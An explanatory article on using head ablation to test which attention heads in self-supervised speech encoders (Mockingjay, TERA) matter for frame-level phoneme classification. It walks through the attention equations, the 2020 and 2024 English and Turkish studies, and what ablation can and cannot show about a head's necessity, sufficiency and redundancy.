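# Head ablation as a test of which attention heads a speech model uses to classify phonemes

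## Attention heads, phoneme labels and ablation

Head ablation tests which attention heads in a trained neural network matter for a task. Attention heads are small parallel units inside a transformer, the network design behind most current speech and language models. An experimenter switches off one or more heads, runs the network again on the same recordings and measures how much worse it does. In speech research the task is often phoneme classification, which means naming the speech sound present at each moment of a recording. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, and Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, applied the method to speech models and concluded that "diagonal" heads, which draw mostly on nearby moments, matter most. The strength of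 that conclusion depends on what the phoneme labels are, what a head computes and exactly what the experimenter removes.

### From sound to frames

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that speech changes all the time, but its statistical properties stay roughly constant within a short enough window. Speech software therefore cuts the recording into short windows and computes a spectrum for each one, which gives the sound's energy at each frequency. It then pools the frequencies into bands spaced along the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception by converting a frequency $f$ in hertz to $1127\ln(1+f/700)$. The logarithm of the energy in each band gives the "log-mel" features that many speech models take as input.

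*TERA* (Liu, Li and Lee, 2020) uses 80 such bands and 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Each window yields one frame, a row of 80 numbers. A second of speech gives about 100 frames, and neighbouring frames share 15 milliseconds of audio. The spectrogram of an utterance with $T$ frames is a table with $T$ rows.

Some sounds, such as vowels, are easy to recognise from one frame because they have energy peaks at characteristic frequencies. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the two lowest peaks lie near 930 and 1,860 hertz for the vowel of "had", and at 540 and 2,581 hertz for the vowel of "she". Stop consonants such as [p] and [b] are harder because they begin with a closure of near silence and end in a burst. A frame from inside the closure gives little evidence of which stop it belongs to, and most of the evidence is in the frames around it.

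### What the labels are

In linguistics, a phone is a category of sound that speakers and listeners can tell apart, and a phoneme is a class of phones that count as a single sound for distinguishing words. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, give the example of the "l" in "milk" and the "l" in "lean". They sound different, but no two English words differ by that alone, so they are variants of one phoneme. One phone can also belong to different phonemes. The stop in "speak", heard in isolation, could be the /p/ of that word or the /b/ of "beak", and only the context shows which. Papers on speech models use the two terms loosely, and in practice the classes are the symbols in a pronunciation dictionary, plus one for silence.

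To train and score a classifier, researchers need to know which phoneme occupies each frame. For some corpora people have done this work. In TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 read sentences, annotators labelled the phones by hand and corrected boundaries that software had placed. For larger corpora researchers use forced alignment, in which software places words and phonemes in time, given a recording and its written transcript. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, describe the two parts that every aligner needs:

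- a pronunciation dictionary, which turns the transcript into a sequence of phonemes;
- an acoustic model, which scores how well a stretch of audio fits each phoneme.

The order of the phonemes is thus known in advance (hence "forced"), and the software only has to find the boundaries at which the sequence best fits the audio. The Montreal Forced Aligner does this with a hidden Markov model, a classical statistical recogniser, whose Gaussian mixtures describe the feature values each sound tends to have. McAuliffe, Socolof and colleagues (2017) first presented the aligner in *Montreal Forced Aligner*.

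The aligner outputs a start and end time for each phoneme. These times are then converted into one label per frame. For example, if a phoneme runs from 0.12 to 0.19 seconds, the seven frames that start in that interval get its label. Frame-level phoneme classification is the task of predicting this label for every frame. The usual score is accuracy, the share of frames for which the prediction matches the label. Every frame counts equally, so long vowels and silences affect the score more than short consonants do.

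These labels contain errors. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds for version 3.0 of the aligner on English, Japanese and Korean, which is good by the standards of the field. But at one frame every 10 milliseconds, a 15-millisecond error mislabels one or two frames, and a typical phoneme lasts only five to ten frames (50 to 100 milliseconds). Even a perfect classifier would therefore disagree with some labels near boundaries. An accuracy of 70% also means different things in different studies, because label sets differ. The TERA work used 41 classes for English, Gopinath and Rodriguez used 48 for Turkish, and work on an earlier model, Mockingjay, used 72 for English.

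### Encoders that learn by repairing spectrograms

Mockingjay and TERA are speech encoders, models that turn each frame of a recording into a new vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the surrounding frames. Both are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from recordings without transcripts or phoneme labels.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Mockingjay*, trained their model to repair damaged input. The procedure selects 15% of the frames in an utterance. In 80% of cases it sets them to zero, in 10% it replaces them with other frames, and in 10% it leaves them unchanged so that the model also sees undamaged speech during training. The model reconstructs the original frames from the context on both sides, and training reduces the L1 error, the sum of absolute differences between the reconstructed and original values. Speech changes smoothly, so a model could fill a one-frame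 gap by copying the neighbouring frames. To prevent this, the procedure damages several consecutive frames at once.

TERA extends this scheme. It alters blocks of seven frames, and also blanks out up to 16 adjacent frequency bands across the whole utterance and adds random noise to the values. A small prediction network on top of the encoder produces the reconstruction, and the researchers discard this network after training. The base version has three transformer layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 36 heads, and represents each frame as a vector of 768 numbers. Mockingjay's base version has the same layout. Its large version has 12 layers and 144 heads, and it stacks three consecutive frames into one step before the first layer.

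Neither model outputs phonemes, so researchers train a readout (many papers call it a probe), a small classifier that predicts the phoneme from the encoder's output for a frame. The simplest readout is linear: it multiplies the 768 numbers in that output by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each class and picks the class with the highest result. With 41 classes, this takes 31,529 parameters, compared with 21.3 million in the TERA base encoder. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed while they trained the readout, so the phoneme labels had no influence on the heads. They also tried a readout with one hidden layer, which can use information that a linear readout cannot, and a linear readout that takes eight windows as input at once.

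The encoder's attention heads were trained to reconstruct corrupted spectrograms, and the readout was trained afterwards to classify phonemes from the encoder's output. Any accuracy figure therefore measures the encoder and readout together.

### One attention layer

The equations come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Let $X$ be the table of vectors that enters a layer, with one row per frame. Each head $h$ has three learned matrices and uses them to compute three new tables:

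$$Q_h = XW^Q_h,\qquad K_h = XW^K_h,\qquad V_h = XW^V_h$$

The rows of $Q_h$ are queries, those of $K_h$ are keys and those of $V_h$ are values. Queries and keys determine how much one frame draws on another. Values are the content that it then receives. The head computes

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O_h = A_hV_h$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query. The product $Q_hK_h^{\top}$ contains one number for every pair of frames, which is large when the query of one matches the key of the other. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps these numbers in a moderate range. Softmax then exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The result $A_h$ is the attention map, a $T$ by $T$ table in which the entry in row $q$ and column $k$ is the weight that frame $q$ gives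 to frame $k$. The head's output $O_h$ is a weighted average of the values.

Take an utterance of three frames, with queries and keys of length 4 and values that are single numbers. Suppose that the query of frame 2 has products 0, 4 and 2 with the three keys. Division by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, their sum is 11.11, and the weights come to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With similar numbers for the other two frames, the attention map could look like this:

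| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 draws on | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Frame 2 draws on | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Frame 3 draws on | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the head's output for frame 2 is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.15.

A layer runs all its heads in parallel, places their outputs side by side and multiplies the result by one more matrix, the output projection $W^O$. One can cut $W^O$ into horizontal blocks, one per head, and the layer's attention output then becomes a plain sum:

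$$\mathrm{Concat}(O_1,\dots,O_H)\,W^O=\sum_{h=1}^{H}O_hW^O_h$$

The two sides are equal, as an appendix to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) explains, but the right-hand side shows each head's contribution separately. The layer adds this sum to its input $X$ (the residual connection), so the heads modify the existing representation rather than replacing it.

The example also has a second head, which spreads its attention evenly over values of 3, 0 and 0, so its output for frame 2 is 1.00. The block of $W^O$ is (1, 2) for the first head and (−1, 1) for the second. The first head therefore contributes 2.15 × (1, 2) = (2.15, 4.30), and the second contributes (−1.00, 1.00). Adding both to a running representation of (0.50, 1.00) for frame 2 gives (1.65, 6.30). Without the first head, the result would be (−0.50, 2.00).

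Mockingjay, like the original transformer, rescales each frame's vector with layer normalisation after the residual addition. Removing one head therefore also slightly changes the scale of everything that remains. A feed-forward network then processes each frame separately, so within the encoder's layers, information passes between frames only through attention.

### Why the maps are not enough

An attention map shows only $A_h$, but what a head adds to the representation also depends on $V_h$ and $W^O_h$. A bright diagonal suggests that a head collects evidence from nearby frames, which could be expected to help with a stop consonant, but it doesn't show how much the head contributes. If the block (1, 2) in the example is set to (0, 0), the first head contributes nothing, although its map stays the same. If all three values instead equal 2, every possible map produces an output of 2, because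 any weighted average of equal numbers is that number. Even when a head adds something substantial, it may be in a form that later layers and the readout never use.

Experiments on text models led to the same conclusion. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could give identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing heavily attended words often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) separated plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had not distinguished. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model relies on. An attention map with a clean diagonal is a plausible explanation of how a model recognises phonemes, but its faithfulness still has to be tested.

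Ablation supplies a test because it changes the head and keeps the rest of the set-up fixed. The recordings, the labels and all the other learned weights stay as they were, and in the basic version so does the readout. The experimenter runs the model once intact and once without head $h$, and compares the scores:

$$\Delta_h = S(\text{intact model}) - S(\text{model without } h)$$

Here $S$ is a score for which higher is better, such as frame accuracy. If the intact model labels 720 of 1,000 frames correctly and the model without the head labels 690 correctly, the ablation effect is 3 percentage points. An effect near zero means removing this head, with all the others still in place, made little difference to the score. A negative effect means the model classified better without the head. The same formula applies to a set of heads, with the whole set removed in the second run.

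Since the two runs differed only in the removal of the head, the removal caused the change in score. No attention map is enough to establish this. The change includes indirect effects, because later layers receive altered input, compute new attention maps from it and pass the results on to the readout. Its size also depends on whether the head's output is replaced with zero, its average output or its output on a different recording.

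## The two studies that removed heads and measured phoneme classification

The claim about diagonal heads is based on two studies. Yang and colleagues released the first as a preprint in June 2020 and presented it that October at Interspeech, a speech research conference. Gopinath and Rodriguez released the second as a preprint in September 2024. They adopted the earlier study's way of grouping heads and ran a similar removal experiment on a smaller model, in Turkish as well as English.

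Both studies used small encoders. The 2020 study used Mockingjay models with about 85 million parameters, and the 2024 study used TERA models with 21.3 million. Liu and colleagues compared TERA with a larger speech encoder from 2020, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with 24 transformer layers and 214.7 million parameters.

### Three Mockingjay models and their heads

Yang and colleagues trained three encoders of the large Mockingjay design, each with 12 layers and 144 heads, on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings. The encoders, named M3, M6 and M9, differ only in how many consecutive frames the training procedure blanks out at once (3, 6 and 9 respectively). With a longer gap, the model has to reconstruct the missing frames from sound further away.

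The original Mockingjay tests give a rough idea of what such an encoder adds. Liu and colleagues trained a linear phoneme classifier on 360 hours of labelled speech. Its accuracy was 49.1% with mel features as input and 64.3% with the output of the large model.

A head's attention maps look similar across utterances, so Yang and colleagues classified heads rather than individual maps. They scored each head on globalness (how flat its attention is), verticality (how strongly all frames attend to the same few frames) and diagonality (how close its attention weight lies to the diagonal). They then ranked all heads by each score and put each head in the category where it ranked highest.

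M3 has the most diagonal heads, and the models trained with longer gaps have more global ones. Heads of all three categories occur fairly evenly across the 12 layers. In every model, the line in a sharp diagonal head lies a little to the left or right of the map's main diagonal, so each frame attends to slightly earlier or later sound rather than to itself. This shift grows with the length of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer gaps lead the models to collect useful information from more distant frames.

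### Block-diagonal heads and phoneme boundaries

The attention maps of some diagonal heads show a chain of square blocks along the diagonal instead of a thin line. Each block covers a short stretch of speech, and each frame in it attends to all the frames in that stretch and little to those outside it. When Yang and colleagues drew the true phoneme boundaries over one of these maps, the block edges seemed to line up with them. They then tested whether an algorithm could find the boundaries from the map alone.

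Yang and colleagues adapted an existing segmentation algorithm, which takes one row of numbers per frame and compares every row with every other. Frames from the same phoneme tend to have similar rows, so a boundary appears where the rows before a point differ from the rows after it. The rows normally contain acoustic features, but Yang and colleagues used the rows of an attention map, so the algorithm had no other information about the sound.

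The test used TIMIT and its hand-corrected boundaries. To count as correct, a predicted boundary had to fall within a 20-millisecond tolerance window. The baseline input was MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a compact description of the spectrum common in segmentation work. The R-value is a segmentation score that is 100 for a perfect result and falls with missed or extra boundaries.

| Input to the segmentation algorithm | R-value |
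|---|---|
| MFCC features | 76.68 |
| Block-diagonal head from M3 | 79.99 |
| Block-diagonal head from M6 | 78.43 |
| Block-diagonal head from M9 | 78.19 |

All three heads outperformed the acoustic features by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Yang and colleagues picked one head per model by hand because it looked block-diagonal, so the scores describe only those heads, not diagonal heads in general. The experiment also did not remove any part of the model.

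The head from M3 scored highest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the training task. A short gap usually lies inside one phoneme, so M3 could learn to fill it from the rest of that phoneme. A gap of nine can cover a whole phoneme, and M9 then has to use sound from outside that phoneme.

The attention maps also differ from acoustic features in how they treat repeated sounds. The researchers found that when the same vowel occurs twice in a sentence, its frames resemble each other in the MFCCs, the mel spectrogram and the encoder's output vectors, even if they are far apart. The corresponding rows of a block-diagonal attention map do not resemble each other, because each frame attends only to nearby frames. They concluded that the block-diagonal heads had learned to ignore distant frames, even similar ones.

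### The phonemes that vertical and global heads attend to

Position alone describes a diagonal head well. For vertical and global heads, Yang and colleagues examined whether the attention depends on which phonemes the frames contain. They built a phoneme relation map for each head from TIMIT recordings, with 39 phoneme classes. For each pair of phonemes $m$ and $n$, the calculation adds up the attention that frames of phoneme $m$ give to frames of phoneme $n$:

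$$P'_h[m,n]=\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[y_q=m]\;\mathbb{1}[y_k=n]\;A^h_u[q,k]\right]$$

Here $A^h_u$ is the attention map of head $h$ for utterance $u$, and $y_q$ is the phoneme label of frame $q$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over utterances.

Silence occurs in every recording, so pairs that include it would dominate these sums. To correct for this, the researchers compared each sum with $P_U[m,n]$, the share of such pairs in the corpus:

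$$P_h[m,n]=\frac{P'_h[m,n]}{P_U[m,n]}-1$$

Suppose 4% of all frame pairs in a corpus run from a certain vowel to silence. A head that places 6% of its attention on those pairs gets an entry of 0.06/0.04 − 1 = 0.5, which indicates a preference. A head that places 1% there gets −0.75, which indicates avoidance.

The maps showed that in some heads every frame attends mostly to silence, and in others to everything except silence. In one head, frames attend more to frames with the same phoneme as their own, and in another they attend less to them. Another head gives more attention to the opening sounds of "chin", "gin", "sin" and "shin".

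Averaging $P_h[m,n]$ over all $m$ shows how strongly a head prefers or avoids phoneme $n$, regardless of which phoneme is attending. Yang and colleagues call a strong preference "focus" and a strong avoidance "neglect". Heads with high verticality focus on specific phonemes, and even slightly higher verticality goes with more focus or neglect. Some diagonal heads appear to neglect every phoneme, but only because they always attend to neighbouring positions, whichever phonemes are there.

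### Cumulative removal of Mockingjay heads

To remove a head, Yang and colleagues set its whole attention map to zero while the trained model ran. This makes the weighted average of the values zero, so the head contributes nothing to the layer's sum. They removed heads cumulatively, starting with the one that scored highest on one measure and continuing down the ranking. They did this separately for globalness, verticality and diagonality, which gave three curves for each task.

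They measured the quality of the encoder's output on three tasks:

- Spectrogram reconstruction, for which they reused the prediction network from the encoder's own training and measured the L1 error against the original.
- Phoneme classification, with a readout that has one hidden layer and labels from the Montreal Forced Aligner.
- Speaker recognition, once for each frame with the same kind of readout, and once for each utterance with a linear readout that takes the average of all frame vectors.

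They trained the phoneme and speaker readouts on 100 hours of LibriSpeech for 50,000 steps and evaluated them on its "test-clean" portion. They do not state explicitly whether they used one readout, trained on the intact encoder, for the whole curve or trained a new one for each set of removed heads.

The results take the form of curves, with no table of values and no percentages in the text, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. Since the order of importance was the same for all three models, Yang and colleagues show the comparison between categories for M3 only:

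| Heads removed first | Reconstruction | Phoneme classification | Speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most diagonal | Large loss within 24 heads | Large loss within 24 heads, then a partial recovery | Large loss within 24 heads |
| Most vertical | Little loss | Little loss, and accuracy can rise | Faster loss than for global heads |
| Most global | Least loss | Accuracy can rise | Least loss |

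Removing the 24 most diagonal heads, one sixth of the model's 144, sharply lowers phoneme accuracy, but removing more heads raises it again. Yang and colleagues attribute this rise to the order of removal. The diagonality ranking includes all the heads, so after the 24th it reaches heads that are more vertical or global than diagonal. In their view, removing those heads helps because vertical and global attention harms phoneme information.

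They offer a possible explanation for how vertical heads affect phoneme classification. A vertical head sends information from the same few frames to every position, whichever phoneme is there. A frame in the middle of a vowel might then receive information about a distant "s", which could obscure the local evidence for the vowel. The same behaviour may be useful for recognising a speaker, because a voice stays the same throughout an utterance. This would fit the finding that removing vertical heads hurt speaker recognition more than removing global heads did.

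Yang and colleagues also removed heads in order of globalness in all three models. Phoneme accuracy rose in each, and global heads mattered less in the models trained with longer gaps. Speaker recognition got worse in all three when the readout used a single frame. The loss was much smaller when the readout averaged over the utterance, which is the more common use. They concluded that one can remove more than half of the heads without hurting performance.

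### Ranking heads by their largest weight

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also used a simpler ranking without categories. They ordered heads by their maximum attention weight and removed those with the lowest maximum first. They included this ranking because earlier work had found it to be a strong baseline.

The two rankings matched on which heads were essential but differed somewhat on which were dispensable. In speaker recognition, removing heads by globalness did less damage than removing them by maximum weight. The first 24 heads removed under each ranking partly overlapped, so the difference came from the small number that were on only one list. Yang and colleagues therefore inferred that the heads found only on the weight list were more important than those found only on the globalness list.

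Most of those heads showed clear neglect in their phoneme relation maps. One of them largely ignored silence. Such a head can be useful without having any large weight. In an utterance of 100 frames, half of them silent, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the 50 non-silent frames has a maximum weight of 0.02, while one that spreads it evenly over all 100 has a maximum of 0.01. The two rank close together by maximum weight, but the first has a clearly lower globalness score, which is calculated from the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues speculated that such heads skip the less useful frames and gather information about the speaker from the rest. They concluded that large weights "do not always reflect the importance of heads".

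### Limiting the attention span

Most heads spread some of their attention over a long range, including many diagonal ones. Removing whole heads therefore does not separate the effect of nearby frames from that of distant ones. In a second ablation, Yang and colleagues kept all 144 heads and limited how far each could reach. They chose a distance $r$ and set

$$A^h_u[q,k]=0\quad\text{whenever } |q-k|>r$$

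in every head and layer. In the three-frame example from the introduction to attention, a limit of $r=1$ removes the weight of 0.09 that frame 1 gives to frame 3. The remaining weights of frame 1 add up to 0.91, and its output falls from 1.42 to 1.15. Frame 2 keeps all its weights because both of its neighbours lie within the limit.

This ablation removes attention by distance rather than by the three head categories. A global head keeps its attention to nearby frames, and a diagonal head loses any attention to more distant ones. Each layer can still pass information one span further than the last, so with 12 layers information may come from as far as $12r$ positions away (each position is three stacked frames), although only through the positions in between.

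The purpose was to check whether distant information helps the model recognise phonemes. The results are again shown as curves without numbers. Yang and colleagues concluded from them that limiting the span, like removing global heads, can improve the encoder's output and make the model faster. Overall, they ranked diagonal heads as the most important, followed by vertical heads and then global heads.

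### English and Turkish TERA models

All of this evidence came from English. Gopinath and Rodriguez suspected that other languages might depend more on distant sounds, and they chose Turkish because of its vowel harmony. The vowel of a Turkish suffix has to match the vowel before it in tongue position and lip rounding. The genitive of *pul* ("stamp") is *pul-un*, and that of *el* ("hand") is *el-in*. A model that uses this pattern has to connect two vowels across the consonant between them, so global heads could matter for Turkish even if removing them from an English model does little damage. Gopinath and Rodriguez were also surprised that diagonal heads were important in speech, because a study of the text model BERT had found that the diagonal entries of its attention maps could be removed without harm.

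They used the 36-head base version of TERA. They took two pretrained English encoders from s3prl, an open-source speech toolkit, one trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and the other on 960 hours. They trained the Turkish encoder themselves on 108 hours of Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The Turkish encoder and the 100-hour English encoder were trained for 200,000 steps, and the 960-hour encoder for 500,000.

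The researchers scored the heads on ten random utterances per language. Most heads fitted one of the three categories, although a few looked mixed, such as partly vertical and partly diagonal. The clearest difference between the English and Turkish models was that the Turkish model had more vertical heads. Its heads also scored as less global and less diagonal on average. In the English model, the strongest global heads were in the first layer and the stronger diagonal heads were in the other two, but the Turkish model had no such arrangement.

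They then computed phoneme relation maps for 200 utterances in each language, averaged over the 12 heads of the last layer. In both languages, phonemes drew mainly on frames of the same phoneme, and vowels did not generally draw more on other vowels, as they might have in Turkish if the model had learned vowel harmony through attention. The maps therefore did not support Gopinath and Rodriguez's hypothesis, although averaging over 12 heads could conceal a single head that links vowels.

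### Phoneme accuracy of the intact TERA models

For phoneme classification, the researchers trained linear readouts for 50,000 steps. The English labels had 41 classes and the Turkish labels had 48, both including silence. The English alignments came with s3prl, and Gopinath and Rodriguez describe them as made by hand. For Turkish, the researchers adapted the Montreal Forced Aligner's acoustic model to the Common Voice recordings, then ran the aligner. Each language had about 20 hours of labelled speech, split 80/20 between training and testing.

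They trained an English and a Turkish readout for each of the three encoders. They call this step "finetuning", but they describe only a linear model trained on top of the encoder. The full results, rounded to one decimal place, are:

| Language of the encoder | Hours of encoder training | Language of the readout | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 960 | English | 72.9% |
| English | 100 | English | 71.5% |
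| Turkish | 108 | English | 47.5% |
| English | 960 | Turkish | 48.6% |
| English | 100 | Turkish | 49.3% |
| Turkish | 108 | Turkish | 49.9% |

On English phonemes, the 100-hour English encoder scored 24 points higher than the Turkish encoder, which was trained on a similar amount of speech. Gopinath and Rodriguez take this gap as evidence that the encoders learn features specific to one language. On Turkish phonemes, the Turkish encoder scored only 0.6 points higher than the 100-hour English one, and no encoder reached 50%.

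They attribute the low Turkish scores mainly to the labels. The aligner had much less Turkish than English speech to learn from. The alignments looked broadly right on inspection, but even small boundary errors change many frame labels. They think about 50% may be close to the highest accuracy a model can reasonably reach on these labels.

### Masking TERA heads by category

For the ablation, Gopinath and Rodriguez used the 100-hour English encoder on English phonemes and the Turkish encoder on Turkish phonemes. Within each category, they masked the highest-scoring head first, then masked the others as well, one at a time. In the 2020 procedure, each ranking instead included every head in the model. Gopinath and Rodriguez do not specify what value replaced a masked head's output, or whether they retrained the readout after masking.

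They also measured accuracy with all 36 heads masked, which provides the all-heads-off baseline:

| Model and task | Intact | All heads masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.5% | about 39% | about 32 points |
| Turkish | 49.9% | about 44.6% | about 5 points |

Without attention, the model has to classify each frame separately, from a window of 25 milliseconds. It still labels well over a third of the frames correctly in both languages. The English model loses far more accuracy without attention than the Turkish model, so ablation can have a much larger effect in English.

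The accuracies for partial masking appear only as curves. When the researchers masked vertical or global heads, accuracy fell slightly overall, with occasional small rises. Some of the Turkish model's many vertical heads may even have harmed phoneme classification.

When Gopinath and Rodriguez masked the diagonal heads, leaving only the vertical and global heads, the model classified phonemes much less accurately in both languages than when they masked every head. They infer that the heads depend on one another, and that vertical and global heads help slightly in the intact model but reduce accuracy when they are the only heads left.

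Accuracy rose slightly towards the end of the diagonal curve. Their explanation, similar to the one from 2020, is that the lowest-scoring diagonal heads also contain some vertical and global attention, which may lower accuracy once the more strongly diagonal heads are removed.

Gopinath and Rodriguez conclude that models across languages "primarily rely on diagonal heads to classify phonemes". They also write that models use these heads to segment phonemes, although their experiments measured only classification. They think removing global and vertical heads has much less effect in either language, so methods for shrinking a model by removing heads may work across languages. But they advise caution and recommend considering the specific task first.

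They say their greatest limitations are the noisy Turkish alignments and the shortage of Turkish speech data, and they draw no strong conclusion about differences between the two languages. For lack of other data, they trained and tested the readouts on recordings already used to pretrain the encoders. The accuracies may therefore poorly predict performance on new speech. They note that a three-layer network may show fewer differences between layers than a larger one would, and they recommend repeating the work with finer categories of heads, more languages and encoders trained on other tasks.

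## Deciding what the test is meant to show

The statement that a model relies on its diagonal heads can mean several things. It may mean that accuracy falls without these heads when everything else stays the same, or that they are enough without any others. It may also mean that their output contains information about phonemes, or that an encoder trained without such heads would do worse. Each claim needs its own experiment:

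| Claim about a set of heads | Experiment | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the trained model needs them | Remove them and keep everything else, including the readout | Accuracy falls |
| Sufficiency: they are enough without other heads | Remove all the other heads | Accuracy stays close to that of the intact model |
| Decodability: their output contains phoneme information | Train a readout on their output alone | The readout does better than always guessing the most common class |
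| Need during training | Train a new encoder without such heads | It scores lower than an encoder trained with them |

### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $H$ be the set of all heads in the encoder, $C$ the set under test, and $S(X)$ the accuracy when only the heads in $X$ are active. The experiments for necessity and sufficiency then measure

$$\text{loss without } C = S(H)-S(H\setminus C),\qquad \text{loss with only } C = S(H)-S(C)$$

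The heads in $C$ are necessary if the model's score drops a lot when they are removed, and sufficient if it drops only a little when they are the only heads kept. Both are matters of degree. Suppose a model scores 72% intact, 45% without its diagonal heads, 60% with only its diagonal heads and 40% with no heads at all. Removing the diagonal heads lowers the score by 27 points, so they are clearly necessary for the full score. On their own they preserve 20 of the 32 points that attention adds, so they are only partly sufficient.

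Kadem and Zheng describe a similar pair of criteria for a faithful explanation. Removing the components it identifies as important should do substantial damage ("comprehensiveness"), and removing those it identifies as unimportant should do little ("sufficiency"). An explanation that sorts heads into important and unimportant ones has to meet both criteria.

The phoneme studies mainly tested necessity. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if an attention pattern is essential, ablating it should immediately make the encoder's output worse. Both studies found a large drop in performance when they removed diagonal heads, but neither reports accuracy with only the diagonal heads left. Gopinath and Rodriguez masked the vertical heads and the global heads in separate runs, so each of those runs still had one of these groups active alongside the diagonal heads. By masking the diagonal heads, they in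 effect tested whether the vertical and global heads are sufficient together, and found that they are not.

The closest test of whether diagonal heads are sufficient is the 2020 finding that more than half of the heads can be removed without hurting performance. But those heads were removed in order of globalness, and the least global heads include sharply focused vertical heads as well as diagonal ones. The result therefore shows that a smaller set of heads is enough, but not that diagonal heads alone would be.

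### Two heads that carry the same cue

A head can contribute to a correct answer without being necessary for it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames lie inside the silent closure of a stop consonant, and the model needs evidence from the burst that follows to label them correctly. Heads A and B both collect this evidence, and each adds 2 to the score of the correct stop. The best competing phoneme scores 1, so the model still labels these frames correctly if either head is removed alone.

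With both heads active, the correct stop scores 4 and wins. If the experimenter removes either head, it still scores 2 and wins. Only when both are gone does it drop to 0 and lose. Now change one number, so that the best competitor scores 3. The correct stop then needs both heads:

| Active heads | Score of the correct stop | Competitor scores 1 | Competitor scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | Correct | Correct |
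| Only A | 2 | Correct | Wrong |
| Only B | 2 | Correct | Wrong |
| Neither | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

When the competitor scores 1, each head is sufficient for these frames but not necessary, so removing one has no effect on accuracy, while removing both lowers it by 10 percentage points. When the competitor scores 3, each head is necessary but not sufficient, and accuracy falls by 10 points whether one head is removed or both. The heads do the same thing in both cases, but single-head ablation gives each an effect of 0 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

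Diagonal heads are good candidates for this kind of redundancy. Neighbouring frames share much of their audio, so a head that attends one frame ahead receives similar evidence to one that attends two frames ahead. The residual connection can also duplicate what a head provides. In the middle of a steady vowel, for example, the frame's own spectrum may already identify the phoneme, so a head that averages over the surrounding frames adds little.

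Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. In a standard example, two people throw stones at a window, and both stones hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. David Lewis developed the counterfactual account of causation in the 1970s. In its simplest form, it counts an event as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Either stone alone would have broken the window, so by this test neither throw caused the break, which most people find hard to accept.

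Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl later proposed an account that handles the case differently, by allowing the test to set other factors to values they did not have. A throw can then count as a cause if the break depends on it when the other person does not throw. The equivalent experiment on heads is to remove B first and then measure the effect of also removing A. In the example with the weaker competitor, removing A has no effect while B is present and an effect of 10 points once B has been removed.

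Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual account of causation along with its problems. Most causal methods in the field change an input or a component and observe how the output changes. This gives more faithful evidence than correlations do, but it can miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

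Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. If B depends on A and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. Suppose that a second-layer head adds 5 to a phoneme's score, and that the phoneme wins with any score above 3. Removing a first-layer head reduces this contribution from 5 to 4, so the second-layer head's output depends on the first-layer head. The label depends on the second-layer head, but removing the first-layer head leaves the label unchanged. To find out whether a head matters for phoneme classification, an experimenter therefore has to measure its effect on the labels, not just its effect on another head that matters.

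### Decodable information and used information

Training a readout on a head's output tests whether the output contains phoneme information, not whether the rest of the model uses it. Suppose a head adds 2 to one number in the representation of every [p] frame and 0 to it for every [b] frame. A readout trained on this head alone could separate the two sounds perfectly. But if later layers ignore that number and the main readout gives it a weight of zero, removing the head changes no labels. In a real example, speech models trained to detect fake recordings, the heads all carry information about the task, but removing some matters more than removing others.

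Yang and colleagues' segmentation experiment likewise shows that phoneme boundaries can be decoded from a block-diagonal head's attention map, but it doesn't show that the model uses those boundaries. Testing Gopinath and Rodriguez's claim that models use diagonal heads to segment phonemes would require removing the heads and measuring segmentation.

A head can also be necessary for phoneme classification even if nobody could decode phonemes from its output. The energy peaks of a vowel depend partly on the length of the speaker's vocal tract, so the same peaks can indicate different vowels for different speakers. A vertical head could summarize the speaker's voice and send the same summary to every frame of an utterance. Because the summary doesn't vary between frames, it cannot distinguish one phoneme from another, but later layers could use it to interpret the peaks in each frame. Removing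 the head would then lower phoneme accuracy.

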